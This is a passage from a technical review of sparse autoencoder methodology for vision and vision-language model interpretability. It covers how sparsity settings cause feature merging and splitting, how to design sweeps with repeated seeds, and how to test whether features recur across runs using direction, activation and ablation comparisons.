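| Keyboard; monitor; merged feature | 0 | 1.33λ | 0.13 | 0.53 |

If the SAE has no room for a third feature, the separate pair gives the lower loss until λ reaches about 0.2, above which the merged feature does. A researcher comparing runs at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.4 would therefore find "keyboard" and "monitor" in the first run's feature table and "computer desk" in the second's, although the underlying model was the same.

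If the dictionary has room for all three features, including them all gives the lowest loss at both settings. Its "keyboard" feature is then active only on images that show a keyboard without a monitor. Someone who relied on the label and used the feature to detect keyboards would miss 8 of every 9 images that contain one.

The training site should affect how often this merging happens. A pooled CLIP embedding represents all the objects in a scene together, while patch tokens often separate the keyboard from the monitor. Merging should also be more common with scenes of many objects than with ImageNet's photographs, which mostly show a single object.

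### Absorption and splitting

Sparsity pressure also leads to an effect called absorption when one property implies another. Every corgi is a dog, so a corgi image would need both a "dog" and a "corgi" feature. The SAE can activate one fewer feature by adding the dog direction to the "corgi" feature and leaving the "dog" feature at zero. The "dog" feature then responds to most dogs but not to corgis, and its top examples don't reveal the gap because they include only images that activate it.

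Braun and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues' finding that one general feature can split into several specific ones in a larger, sparser dictionary. A narrow feature fits its own inputs more closely than a broad one, so an SAE with spare features can reconstruct those inputs better with a single active feature. Braun and colleagues point out that, in the limit, a dictionary could contain one direction for every data point. Finding twenty dog-breed features is therefore weak evidence that dogs have a special role in the model, since the SAE may just have been wide enough to split a general dog feature by breed.

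### What happens when k is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that a low k also causes merging in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, even though these have no sparsity penalty. When an input contains more properties than the SAE can activate latents for, the SAE can reduce its error by making one direction represent two properties.

In their worked example, property 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with property 2 on another 40%. Both have size 1, and only one feature may be active at a time. A feature that points exactly along property 1 leaves no error on the first group and an error of 1 on the second, for an average of 0.4 across all inputs. A direction made of 0.6 parts property 1 and 0.4 parts property 2, rescaled to length 1, leaves errors of 0.31 and 0.08, which lowers the average to 0.15. Using one feature for property 1 and the other for the sum of both properties removes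 the error altogether, but then no feature represents property 2 alone.

They also prove a more general result for a simplified SAE without offsets. If some inputs contain more than k properties, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent moves away from it even if training starts there.

The experiments use synthetic data with known features. In one, each of five properties occurs in 40% of inputs, so an input has two on average, and property 0 is positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 finds all five. With an L0 of 1.8, an SAE that starts from the correct dictionary drifts away from it, and the features for the other four properties gain a positive component of property 0. This component is negative if the correlation is negative, and absent if there is no correlation. By analogy, a "sofa" feature in a vision-language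 SAE might contain a small negative "shark" component, because sofas and sharks rarely appear in the same photograph.

The experiments do not quite match the proof, which predicts a positive mixture for any two properties that sometimes occur together. A likely reason is that trained SAEs have a decoder offset, which can supply the average amount of a missing property. Mixing then helps only if that property is either more common or less common than average when the other is present.

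A larger test has 50 properties, of which 11 are present on average. At an L0 of 5, every SAE feature is a mixture. At 18, some features are mixtures but many are still correct. An SAE that starts at an L0 of 20 and moves down to 11 during training finds the correct features, while one that starts at 2 and moves up to 11 still has many wrong ones at the end. Several groups raise λ gradually from zero to avoid dead features, which also brings L0 to its final value from above, the safer direction.

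### How to read a sweep

A sweep usually appears as a curve. Each trained SAE is a point, with L0 on one axis and reconstruction quality on the other. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure quality with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation vector. An $R^2$ of 0.9 means that the squared error is 10% of the total variance. Some papers report that remaining share instead, under the name fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The curve normally rises steeply at first and then flattens, because each additional active feature has less left to explain. One type of SAE reconstructs better than another only if it does so at the same L0.

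Papadimitriou and colleagues ran such a sweep on the vision-language models CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. They passed COCO, a set of captioned photographs, through each model and trained on 600,000 normalised embeddings. They compared the four SAE types above and Semi-NMF, an older technique that factorises the matrix of activations. All the SAEs reconstructed better than Semi-NMF at the same L0, and BatchTopK was slightly better than the other SAEs. TopK and BatchTopK also trained more reliably and needed less tuning, so the group used BatchTopK for the rest of the study.

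Fel and colleagues found the same ranking of SAEs over older methods in the image encoders ConvNeXt, DINO, SigLIP and ViT. Of these, only SigLIP learned from text as well as images. On DINOv2, Semi-NMF explained 67% of the variance and the related Convex-NMF explained 55%, well below any of the SAEs.

These curves help researchers choose between methods, but they do not show which features appear or disappear as L0 changes. Good reconstruction can also be a sign of wrong features. In the 50-property test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited a dictionary of the true properties to an L0 of 5 and measured a squared error of 4.88. The trained SAE, whose features were all mixtures of properties, had an error of 2.73. Choosing the dictionary with the lower error at a low L0 would therefore mean rejecting the correct one.

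Zhao and colleagues report a small sweep on activations from the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B, a multimodal language model. They give a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.0063 at k = 3, 0.0046 at k = 6 and 0.0034 at k = 12, so each doubling of k removes about a quarter of the remaining error. The absolute values are doubtful, because their training log for a run at k = 6 shows 94% of the variance explained, which would make the FVU about 0.06. The log also lists a raw reconstruction loss of about 0.0045, so the reported FVUs may be mislabeled raw losses.

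### Why λ values do not compare

The effect of a given λ depends on how the activations are scaled, and it can also differ between layers of the same model under the same training recipe. The table shows SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained on GPT2-small, a language-only model. Each SAE began with 46,080 features, and a feature counts as live if it was active at least once on 500,000 tokens. The last column shows how much the model's prediction loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

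| Layer | λ | L0 | Live features | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 4 | 18.4 | 18,000 | 0.101 |
| 6 | 4 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | 6 | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
| 10 | 6 | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 10 | 74.9 | 28,000 | 0.202 |

In GPT2-small, a λ of 4 produces an L0 of 18 at layer 2 and 69 at layer 6. To compare layers at a similar sparsity, we would have to use different values of λ (0.8, 4 and 10). CLIP and LLaVA differ far more than two layers of GPT2-small do, so we can infer almost nothing about whether their SAEs are similarly sparse from the fact that both used λ = 1.

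The live-features column shows that, at layer 2, the higher λ also leaves fewer than half as many live features. A λ sweep therefore also varies the number of features in use, so a merged feature at high λ may result from the penalty, the smaller live dictionary or both. Reporting the number of live features next to L0 at every setting shows this change.

A single L0 can also hide a difference between images and text. In the LLaMA-based model that Kravets and colleagues tested, the text SAE had far more active features on image tokens than on text tokens at every depth. Suppose a sequence contains 576 image tokens with 80 active features each and 64 text tokens with 20 each. The mean L0 is 74, close to the image figure but nearly four times the text figure. Papers should report L0 separately for each modality.

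### Rules for choosing a setting

A common rule is to pick the sparsity level at the elbow, the point where the reconstruction curve starts to flatten. This needs no labels, but the elbow's position depends partly on the range and scale of the plot. The rule also relies on reconstruction error, which can be lower for mixed features than for correct ones. Squared error gives most weight to whatever makes up most of the activation, which may not be what the model uses. To test this, Braun and colleagues trained another SAE at layer 6 of GPT2-small to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. It raised the prediction loss by the same amount as the ordinary SAE, but with an L0 of 27.5 instead of 69.4. A good part of what the ordinary SAE reconstructs therefore matters little to the output.

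Other groups fix L0 in advance. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) sets it to 50 for two multimodal language models, LLaVA-MORE and PaliGemma 2. This makes L0 easy to compare across layers and models, but it assumes that one value suits them all. The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 features for their 50 synthetic properties, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6.

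Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a rule based on the decoder alone. If many features contain a bit of the same property, their directions overlap. They therefore compute the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions in one SAE:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(v_i, v_j) \rvert$$

On the synthetic data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is lowest at the correct L0. The test on real models used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on two language-only models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with three seeds at each L0. It compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with sparse probing, in which a classifier detects a labelled property from only a few SAE features. Over more than 100 probing tasks, accuracy peaked at an L0 of around 200, just above the point where $c_{\text{dec}}$ starts to climb steeply.

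The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that a very low L0 harms these SAEs, but it does not establish one correct value. For one Gemma layer, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is nearly flat over a wide range of L0. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to be active too often and others too rarely, which suggests that no single value suits every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. There can also be a correct L0 only if the model represents a definite list of properties as directions, which is true of the synthetic data by construction but uncertain for real models.

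If the result carries over to vision-language models, many published SAEs are too sparse. PaliGemma 2 contains Gemma-2-2B, for which the best L0 on text was about 200, yet its SAEs have a target L0 of 50. Rajaram and colleagues' SAEs on LLaVA-Next have a mean L0 of 5. However, the PaliGemma SAEs are half as wide as the text SAEs and were trained on image-question pairs instead of general text, so the figure of 200 does not transfer directly. A sweep of $c_{\text{dec}}$ on image and text tokens would be an easy way to check, since it needs no labels.

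Where labels exist, researchers can choose the setting that does best on a downstream test. Olson and colleagues ran such a test across their sweeps on CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet, training a linear classifier on the SAE's activations for ImageNet photographs and testing it on unusual versions of the same classes, such as sketches and artworks. DINOv2's accuracy stayed much the same across the settings, while CLIP's fell when the penalty λ was high. The results are plotted against λ, and the same λ makes CLIP's codes sparser, which could explain part of the difference.

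Whether SAE activations appear to improve downstream accuracy can depend on the test set. With λ at 0.5, replacing DINOv2's embeddings with SAE activations raised accuracy by 3.6 points on a set of difficult photographs but lowered it by 8.8 points on artistic renditions. Accuracy on either set would not show whether the SAE had lost its features for lighting or texture, as long as the classes remained easy to separate.

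The most defensible procedure combines these rules. Researchers can use $c_{\text{dec}}$ to exclude settings that are clearly too low, choose among the rest with a test close to the intended use, and publish results for the neighbouring settings too. A feature that appears only at the chosen setting deserves less confidence than one that also appears at the neighbouring settings.

### Telling an effect of λ from an effect of the seed

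Even this comparison can mislead if each setting has only one run. Using the same seed does not help, because the outcome at each λ is still a single draw. Papadimitriou and colleagues mention no repeated runs for their sweep in the main text. In Zhao and colleagues' sweep, SAE++ has a higher error than a rival method, MSAE, at k = 3 and k = 12 but a lower one at k = 6, with gaps between 3% and 7%. With only one value for each method and setting, we can't tell whether k affects the ranking or whether another seed would reverse it.

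The problem is worse for individual features. Suppose a "koala" feature has a 50% chance of appearing in any run, whatever the value of λ. In a sweep with one run at each of five λ values, there are 32 equally likely patterns of presence and absence. In 8 of them, the feature switches exactly once, from absent to present or the reverse. A quarter of such features would therefore seem to appear or disappear once λ passes some threshold, although λ has no effect on them.

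Repeating each setting solves this. A suitable design is to train 25 SAEs, using the same five seeds at each of five λ values and keeping the activations, width and training length fixed. A short pilot can find λ values that space L0 evenly on a log scale, for example near 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. Each seed should fix the starting weights and the data order, and the report should include L0 and the number of live features for all 25 runs.

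For a single number such as $R^2$, the spread among the five seeds at one λ shows how much the result varies by chance. If the standard deviation across seeds is $s$ at each setting, two λ averages must differ by more than about 1.5$s$ for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

For whole dictionaries, the 25 runs form 300 pairs:

| Pairs of runs | Number | What differs |
|---|---|---|
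| Same λ, different seeds | 50 | Seed |
| Different λ, same seed | 50 | λ |
| Different λ, different seeds | 200 | Both |

The useful comparison is between the first and last rows. If dictionaries that differ in both λ and seed agree as well as those that differ only in seed, λ has no visible effect beyond the seed's. If they agree less, the shortfall measures the effect of λ. Pairs with the same seed are a poor baseline because a shared starting point may make their dictionaries more alike. Agreement between seeds may also change with sparsity, so the baseline for each pair of λ values should be the average agreement between seeds at those two values. The 300 pairs come from 25 runs, so error bars should be computed by resampling runs instead of pairs.

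For a single feature, researchers can count how many of the five runs at each λ contain it. Counts of 0, 0, 2, 5 and 5 suggest an effect of λ, while 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 suggest chance. When many features are checked, however, even a clear pattern can arise by chance. A feature with an even chance of appearing in each run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being absent from all five runs at one given λ and present in all five at another, so about four in 4,096 such features would show this pattern by luck.

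This design takes five times as much compute as an ordinary sweep, but it is feasible. Fel and colleagues trained at five sparsity levels and measured agreement across four runs, for several methods and four image encoders. A group with less compute could use three λ values and three seeds, for a total of nine runs. Both designs need a rule for deciding when features from two runs count as the same, in order to compare dictionaries or count how many runs a feature appears in.

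## How can one tell whether two runs found the same feature?

The features of an SAE come in no particular order. Even if two runs learned identical features, "koala" could be feature 212 in one and feature 3,904 in the other, and comparing the two feature tables row by row would show no agreement. We therefore need a way to pair features across runs and a test of whether paired features are the same.

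Researchers use three kinds of test. A direction test compares the two features' decoder directions. An activation test checks whether the features are active on the same inputs, and equally strongly. An effect test removes each feature in turn from the vision-language model and compares the changes in the model's output. Most published stability figures come from direction tests, which need only the weights of the two SAEs. But two features with nearly the same direction can be active on different parts of an image, and removing them can then change the model's output in different ways.

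### Pairing features by direction

The usual procedure starts with the cosine between every decoder direction in one SAE and every decoder direction in the other. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Stability is the mean cosine of the resulting pairs:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(v_i,\ w_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

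Here $v_i$ and $w_j$ are the decoder directions of the two SAEs, $n$ is the width of each, and $\pi$ pairs feature $i$ of the first with feature $\pi(i)$ of the second. Fel et al. and Papadimitriou et al. both use this measure. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report one minus this value, so a lower number means closer agreement.

A simpler measure, nearest-neighbour cosine, matches each feature to the closest direction in the other SAE, even if several features share a neighbour. The invented cosines below show how the two measures differ. Features A1 to A3 come from one run and B1 to B3 from another.

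| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

Pairing the two closest features, A1 and B1, first would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 0.95 + 0.16 + 0.60 = 1.71. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.60 = 2.30. This is the highest total among the six possible pairings, so the Hungarian algorithm returns it. Stability is 2.30 / 3, or 0.77. The nearest-neighbour cosines of the A features are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.82. Those of the B features are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.78, so this measure depends on which run's features one starts from.

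A1 and A2 have the same nearest neighbour, B1. This could happen if the second run merged two features that the first run kept apart. The nearest-neighbour mean hides such a merger because it counts B1 twice.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared the two measures on language-only models. The choice made little difference because one-to-one pairing gave most features their nearest neighbour. They prefer one-to-one pairing on principle, and they count a feature as shared only if pairing by encoder rows and pairing by decoder directions give it the same partner, with both cosines at least 0.7. The encoder condition is useful because a feature's encoder row helps determine which inputs activate it.

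The 0.7 threshold is a convention, but it has some support. In the language model Pythia-160M, the cosines of the pairs cluster around two values, one high and one low. Paulo and Belrose also show the labels of a few pairs. At a cosine of 0.97, both labels describe adverbs of frequency, and at 0.75, both describe percent signs. At 0.44, one label describes abbreviations in legal citations and the other describes punctuation marks. These examples don't test the threshold, because the pairs were selected partly by how well their labels scored.

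Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a close relative of stability called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lvert \cos(v_i,\ w_{\pi(i)}) \big\rvert$$

Despite its name, the score compares directions, not activations. If the two dictionaries differ in width, $n$ is the smaller width. Because of the absolute value, a direction and its exact opposite get a perfect score. This is suitable when the property being measured can be positive or negative. But activations in an ordinary ReLU SAE are never negative, so a feature cannot replace one that points the opposite way. The absolute value can therefore overstate agreement between such SAEs.

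### Why a mean cosine of 0.5 does not mean that half the features recur

Fel and colleagues measured a stability of around 0.5 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2, a vision-only encoder. As a first approximation, they took this to mean that only half the concepts remain after a change of seed, while the other half are new and orthogonal to the old ones. That is one way to get a mean of 0.5, but there are many others:

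| Cosines of the matched pairs | Mean | Pairs at 0.7 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Half at 1, half at 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| All at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 30% at 0.95, 70% at 0.31 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 60% at 0.75, 40% at 0.125 | 0.50 | 60% |

If no cosine is negative, a mean of 0.5 could occur with anywhere from zero to about 71% of features recurring (0.5 divided by 0.7). Only the first row fits Fel and colleagues' interpretation.

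One of their own examples does not fit this. They show a feature that was the second most important for "rabbit" in one run and say that it has no counterpart in another run, where its cosine is 0.58. A feature they count as missing therefore still counts as 0.58 in the average. If every pair in the two dictionaries had a cosine of 0.58, stability would be higher than the value they report, even though no feature would have recurred by their own standard.

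Paulo and Belrose found two peaks in the distribution of cosines for Pythia, which suggests that features may sometimes fall into two groups, recurring and new. However, the new features' cosines need not cluster at zero, and DINOv2's distribution may differ from a language model's. Papers should therefore report the distribution of cosines, or the share above a stated threshold, alongside the mean.

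### What unrelated directions would score

Even unrelated dictionaries have a stability above zero, because the algorithm looks for the best partners available. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 768 dimensions, this is 0.036. The best of $m$ random directions has a cosine of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}}$$

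With 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, this gives √(2 × 8.32 / 768), or about 0.15. That is slightly too high, and a closer calculation gives about 0.13. The chance level rises slowly with width, and the same formula gives only about 0.16 for 32,768 directions. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore far above chance in this setting, while a mean of 0.15 is hardly evidence of agreement.

This floor also changes the share of recurring features implied by a mean of 0.5. Suppose a share $p$ of features returns exactly and the rest have partners at the chance level of 0.15. Then $p + 0.15(1 - p) = 0.5$, so $p$ is about 41%. This still assumes that features either return exactly or not at all.

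The true floor may be higher, because real activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions. If both dictionaries lay almost entirely within the same 100 dimensions, the formula would give 0.41. A control with the same geometry as the real activations is therefore a better baseline than the formula.

Song and colleagues tested whether agreement between runs indicates correct features, but they used a small space, where chance agreement is much higher. They generated data from 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, with 3 active in each data point, and trained five TopK and five standard ReLU SAEs from different starting weights. For both types, agreement between runs followed the same trend as agreement with the true directions. The final MCC with the true directions was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for ReLU.

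The TopK result is good evidence that, under ideal conditions, agreement between runs can indicate that they recovered the true features. The ReLU result needs a baseline. By a rough calculation, two unrelated sets of 16 directions in 8 dimensions would have an MCC of about 0.6, so 0.63 may be no better than chance. (The formula above is too inaccurate to use in so few dimensions.) The SAEs also had the correct number of features, and the TopK SAEs had the correct k, but researchers know neither number for a real model. If k is too low, separate runs could agree because they all merge the same properties.

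### How a shared offset raises every cosine

If all activation vectors share a large component, their cosines are high even when the remaining parts are unrelated. Suppose two vectors are each the sum of a shared vector $\mu$ and an individual part, and the individual parts have equal length and are orthogonal to each other and to $\mu$. The cosine between the two vectors is then the fraction of each vector's squared length that comes from $\mu$. If that fraction is 30%, the cosine is 0.3.

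Brzozowski and Chung measured this effect by grouping activation vectors into clusters and averaging each cluster to get its centroid. Subtracting the overall mean (centring) reduced the mean cosine between pairs of centroids from 0.298 to −0.001 for DINOv2, and from 0.362 to 0.002 for layer 6 of Pythia-160M.

The problem mainly affects methods that start from centroids or keep their directions close to the data. Two unrelated dictionaries with this geometry could reach a stability of around 0.4, with 0.3 from the shared component and about 0.1 from the best available match among the rest. An ordinary SAE has a decoder offset that can represent the common component, and its directions are free to move away from that component, so not every published stability value is 0.3 too high.

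It can be hard to tell whether a study centred its data. Fel and colleagues state that they standardized every coordinate, which includes subtracting its mean. Brzozowski and Chung examined the study's public notebook and software library and found no such step in either. The notebook's values therefore come from uncentred data, but the results in the paper may have been produced differently.

In vision-language models, two unrelated image features could also have an inflated cosine because of how the embeddings are centred. Papadimitriou and colleagues cite earlier findings that image and text embeddings lie in separate cones of the shared space. Subtracting one overall mean from a mixture of the two leaves the image vectors offset in one direction and the text vectors in another. Repeating the comparison after centring each modality separately would show how much of the agreement comes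 from this offset.

### What a change of seed changes

A seed can control an SAE's starting weights, the order of its training data or both. Studies that report "different seeds" differ in which of these they change. Brzozowski and Chung compared three such studies, partly by reading their code. The table adds two more, including *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026).

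| Study | Model | Starting weights | Data order | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Language-only | Varied | Fixed | Up to 9 |
| Song and colleagues | Synthetic data and language-only | Varied | Fixed | 5 on synthetic data |
| Fel and colleagues, archetypal SAEs | Image encoders | Decoder fixed, encoder varied | Varied | 4 |
| Papadimitriou and colleagues | SigLIP 2, vision-language | Varied | Not stated | 5 |
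| Li | DINOv2 and SigLIP image encoders | Varied | Varied | 5 per setting |

An archetypal SAE builds its decoder directions from centroids. In the version by Fel and colleagues, all runs start from the same centroids, so their dictionaries are identical before training begins. The dictionaries may therefore agree after training only because they started out the same. Brzozowski and Chung use "stability" for agreement at the end of training and "stabilization" for convergence from different starting points. Only stabilization shows that separate runs learned the same features from the data.

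The same problem can arise with ordinary SAEs. Paulo and Belrose mention an earlier study that matched features between neighbouring layers of the language model Gemma 2. The SAEs it used all had the same starting seed, so the matches may be partly due to their shared starting weights.

To judge whether another research group would find the same features, a reader needs runs that vary both sources. Those runs still share the same training data, and Fel and colleagues saw a similar lack of stability when they altered 5% or 10% of the dataset.

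### Why direction is not enough

A direction test ignores when a feature is active. The usual measure of agreement between two features' activations is the cosine between their lists of activations over the same tokens. If $z_t$ and $z'_t$ are the two activations on token $t$, it is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t z_t z'_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t z_t^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_t z_t'^2}}$$

Suppose two features are each active on 100 image tokens, always with strength 1, and both are active on 60 of the same tokens. Then ρ is 60 / 100, or 0.6, whatever the features' directions are.

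Li uses an altered copy of each SAE to show how badly a direction test can fail. The copy keeps every decoder direction but swaps the encoder rows and offsets among the features. Each feature then has a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its original but responds to different inputs. In all 640 pairs tested, removing the copy's feature failed to reproduce the effect of removing the original. Training does not normally produce such an extreme case, but it can produce milder ones, such as a "wheel" direction whose feature is active on cars in one run and on both cars and bicycles in another.

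### Comparing the effects of removing two features

Li trained SAEs on two image encoders, DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP. DINOv2 base and the SigLIP encoder each have 12 layers. The three main settings are layer 6 of DINOv2 and layer 11 of SigLIP, both with 6,144 SAE features, and layer 11 of DINOv2 with 3,072, which Li calls half width. Li used a fourth setting, layer 11 of DINOv2 at full width (6,144 features), only to develop the method.

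Each setting has five ReLU SAEs trained from different seeds on 4,000 photographs from COCO. Li sampled 128 features from each SAE, or 640 per setting, and used decoder cosine to pair each feature with its match in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

The test works as follows. At the chosen layer, Li subtracts a feature's contribution, its activation times its decoder direction, from every token. The encoder's remaining layers then run on the edited tokens, and Li records how all the output vectors change. This intervention is an ablation. Li repeats it with the matched feature from the other SAE and compares the two changes over 500 photographs that neither SAE saw in training:

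$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change from removing the original feature, and $\delta'$ is the change from removing its match. Identical effects give an error of 0, a match with no effect gives 1, and equally large effects at right angles give 2.

A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half as large as the original effect. A match with half the original effect just passes. The measure is not symmetric. If we swapped the two features in that example, the match would have twice the original effect, ε would be 1 and the pair would fail.

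| Setting | Active features per token | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass | Share that passes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6 | 552 | 512 | 304 | 12% (10–14%) |
| SigLIP layer 11 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41% (38–45%) |
| DINOv2 layer 11, half width | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 | 70% (67–73%) |

Every pair that passed had decoder and encoder cosines both above 0.7, but many pairs above that level failed. Using 0.7 as the threshold would count 20%, 52% and 79% of the pairs as recurring. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that meet this threshold have different effects. The threshold therefore works as a minimum requirement, but meeting it does not show that two features are interchangeable.

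The counts hardly changed on 500 further photographs, where 316, 1,045 and 1,783 pairs passed. Loosening the chosen bound of 0.25 does not remove the problem. The shares are 16%, 46% and 75% with a bound of 0.5, and 7.5%, 34% and 61% with a bound of 0.1. The intervals in the table reflect only Li's sampling of features, so they do not show how much the results would vary with five new SAEs.

### Controls and split features

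Li ran three controls to see how often unrelated features would pass. One compared trained features with those of SAEs whose decoder directions were frozen at their random starting values while their encoders trained. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. This is a weak control because, as the chance level shows, random directions in 768 dimensions are almost never close enough to pass.

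In a more demanding control, Li trained SAEs on artificial Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. These SAEs could learn the overall shape of the data but nothing about photographs. None of the 2,560 pairs passed for SigLIP, and one passed for DINOv2 at half width. Li did not run this control at layer 6. The last control kept the trained SAEs but swapped matches among the sampled features, and none of its 4,608 pairs passed. The 12% at layer 6 is low, but well above what unrelated features produce.

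A pair could also fail because of feature splitting, where the second SAE divides a feature into several and no single match can replace it. Li tested this by building a replacement from several of the second SAE's features. Adding up to eight features one at a time raised the number of passes by at most five in any setting. Using a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features raised passes slightly more, from 304, 1,057 and 1,790 to 345, 1,104 and 1,852. Splitting therefore explains only a small part of the failures.

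### From direction and activation to effect

The effect test is slow because the encoder must run its later layers again for every feature. A cheaper alternative compares what the two features add at the edited layer itself. Let $v$ and $v'$ be their decoder directions, each of length 1, and let $c$ be the cosine between them. The total squared difference between their contributions is

$$\sum_t \lVert z'_t v' - z_t v \rVert^2 = \sum_t z_t'^2 + \sum_t z_t^2 - 2c \sum_t z_t z'_t$$

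As before, we divide by the squared size of the original feature's contribution, $\sum_t z_t^2$. Let $r$ be the length of the match's activation list divided by the length of the original's. The first term becomes $r^2$, the second becomes 1, and the sum in the third becomes $r\rho$. The result is the layer error:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Suppose the decoder cosine is 0.95, the activation cosine is 0.90 and the match is 10% stronger overall, so $r$ is 1.1. The layer error is 1 + 1.21 − 2 × 1.1 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.33, which is above the 0.25 limit despite the high decoder cosine. If the activation cosine were 0.95, the error would be 0.22, which is within the limit.

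For given values of $c$ and ρ, the formula gives the lowest error, $1 - (c\rho)^2$, when $r = c\rho$. This is at most 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87, so a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 cannot pass at the edited layer, even if both features are active on exactly the same tokens.

### How well cheaper rules predict the effect

Li compared two ways of predicting whether a pair would pass. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine at least 0.71. Li fitted both thresholds on the development setting and then left them unchanged. The layer rule predicts a pass if the layer error, measured on separate photographs, is at most 0.25. The table counts wrong predictions among the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

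| | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 | DINOv2 layer 11, half width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine rule, all errors | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Cosine rule, failing pairs it accepts | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Layer rule, all errors | 34 | 23 | 34 |
| Pairs with different effect-test results on two halves of the photographs | 28 | 41 | 46 |

The error rates are low, at most 3.4% for the cosine rule and 1.3% for the layer rule, but many pairs are easy to classify. At layer 6 of DINOv2, a rule that rejected every pair would be right 88% of the time. The cosine rule rejects 53 of the 304 pairs that pass there, or 17%. Its errors are mostly wrong rejections, since it seldom accepts a pair with a different effect.

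The last row shows roughly how much error is unavoidable. When Li applies the effect test separately to each half of the 500 photographs, the results differ for 28 to 46 pairs. The layer rule makes a similar number of errors, so it has little room to improve.

Its success is less surprising at layer 11, because only one layer remains to change the result. The rank correlation between layer error and output error is 0.98 in both layer 11 settings, compared with 0.86 at layer 6, where six layers remain.

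In rare cases, the later layers enlarge a small difference. One pair of features in DINOv2 at half width had a layer error of 0.18 and an output error of 0.45 on a third set of photographs. Li had selected it as one of eight pairs with persistent disagreements, and it was the only one whose disagreement held up when the new photographs were resampled. The effect test is still worth running for a feature that matters to a conclusion. At layer 6, it takes about 1.1 seconds per pair, compared with 0.01 seconds for the layer rule.

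SigLIP compares images with text only through the pooled embedding. When Li measured the effect on this embedding alone, 1,094 of the 2,560 SigLIP pairs (43%) passed, close to the 41% for the full output. Both rules made more errors when predicting the pooled-embedding result, with 105 for the cosine rule and 62 for the layer rule.

### Which of these results Li planned in advance

Before measuring the three settings, Li chose the 0.25 bound, the random-decoder and Gaussian controls, the cosine rule and three comparisons. Li also set a margin by which matched pairs had to pass more often than control pairs, and they met it in every setting.

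Another planned comparison was meant to show whether the effect test adds anything to the two cosines. To pass, the effect test had to give the same result on both halves of the photographs more often than the cosine rule matched the effect test, again by a set margin. It did so only at layer 6 of DINOv2, by a single pair, and in no setting on the further photographs. The planned analysis therefore gives little reason to prefer the effect test to a strict cosine rule, although it shows that a threshold of 0.7 is too low.

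After seeing the results, Li added the layer rule, the control that exchanged matches, the alternative bounds for the three settings and the measurement on the pooled embedding. Analyses added at that stage may be chosen because they happen to work. To check for this, Li sampled another 128 features from each SAE and applied the rules with the same thresholds. The layer rule made 32 to 38 errors per setting, and the cosine rule made 58 to 63. The layer rule's advantage is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky choice of features, but both samples came from the same trained SAEs.

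Li also planned to check whether features that pass keep their label in the other SAE. Li labeled a feature with a COCO object category if that category's outlines covered at least half of the feature's activation. More than nine in ten features received no label, so Li could not make the comparison. Among the few labeled pairs, all 201 that passed had matching labels, but so did 29 of the 30 that failed. Two features can evidently share a label such as "dog" and still have different effects, so a matching label is weaker evidence than a matching ablation.

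### How far the effect results apply

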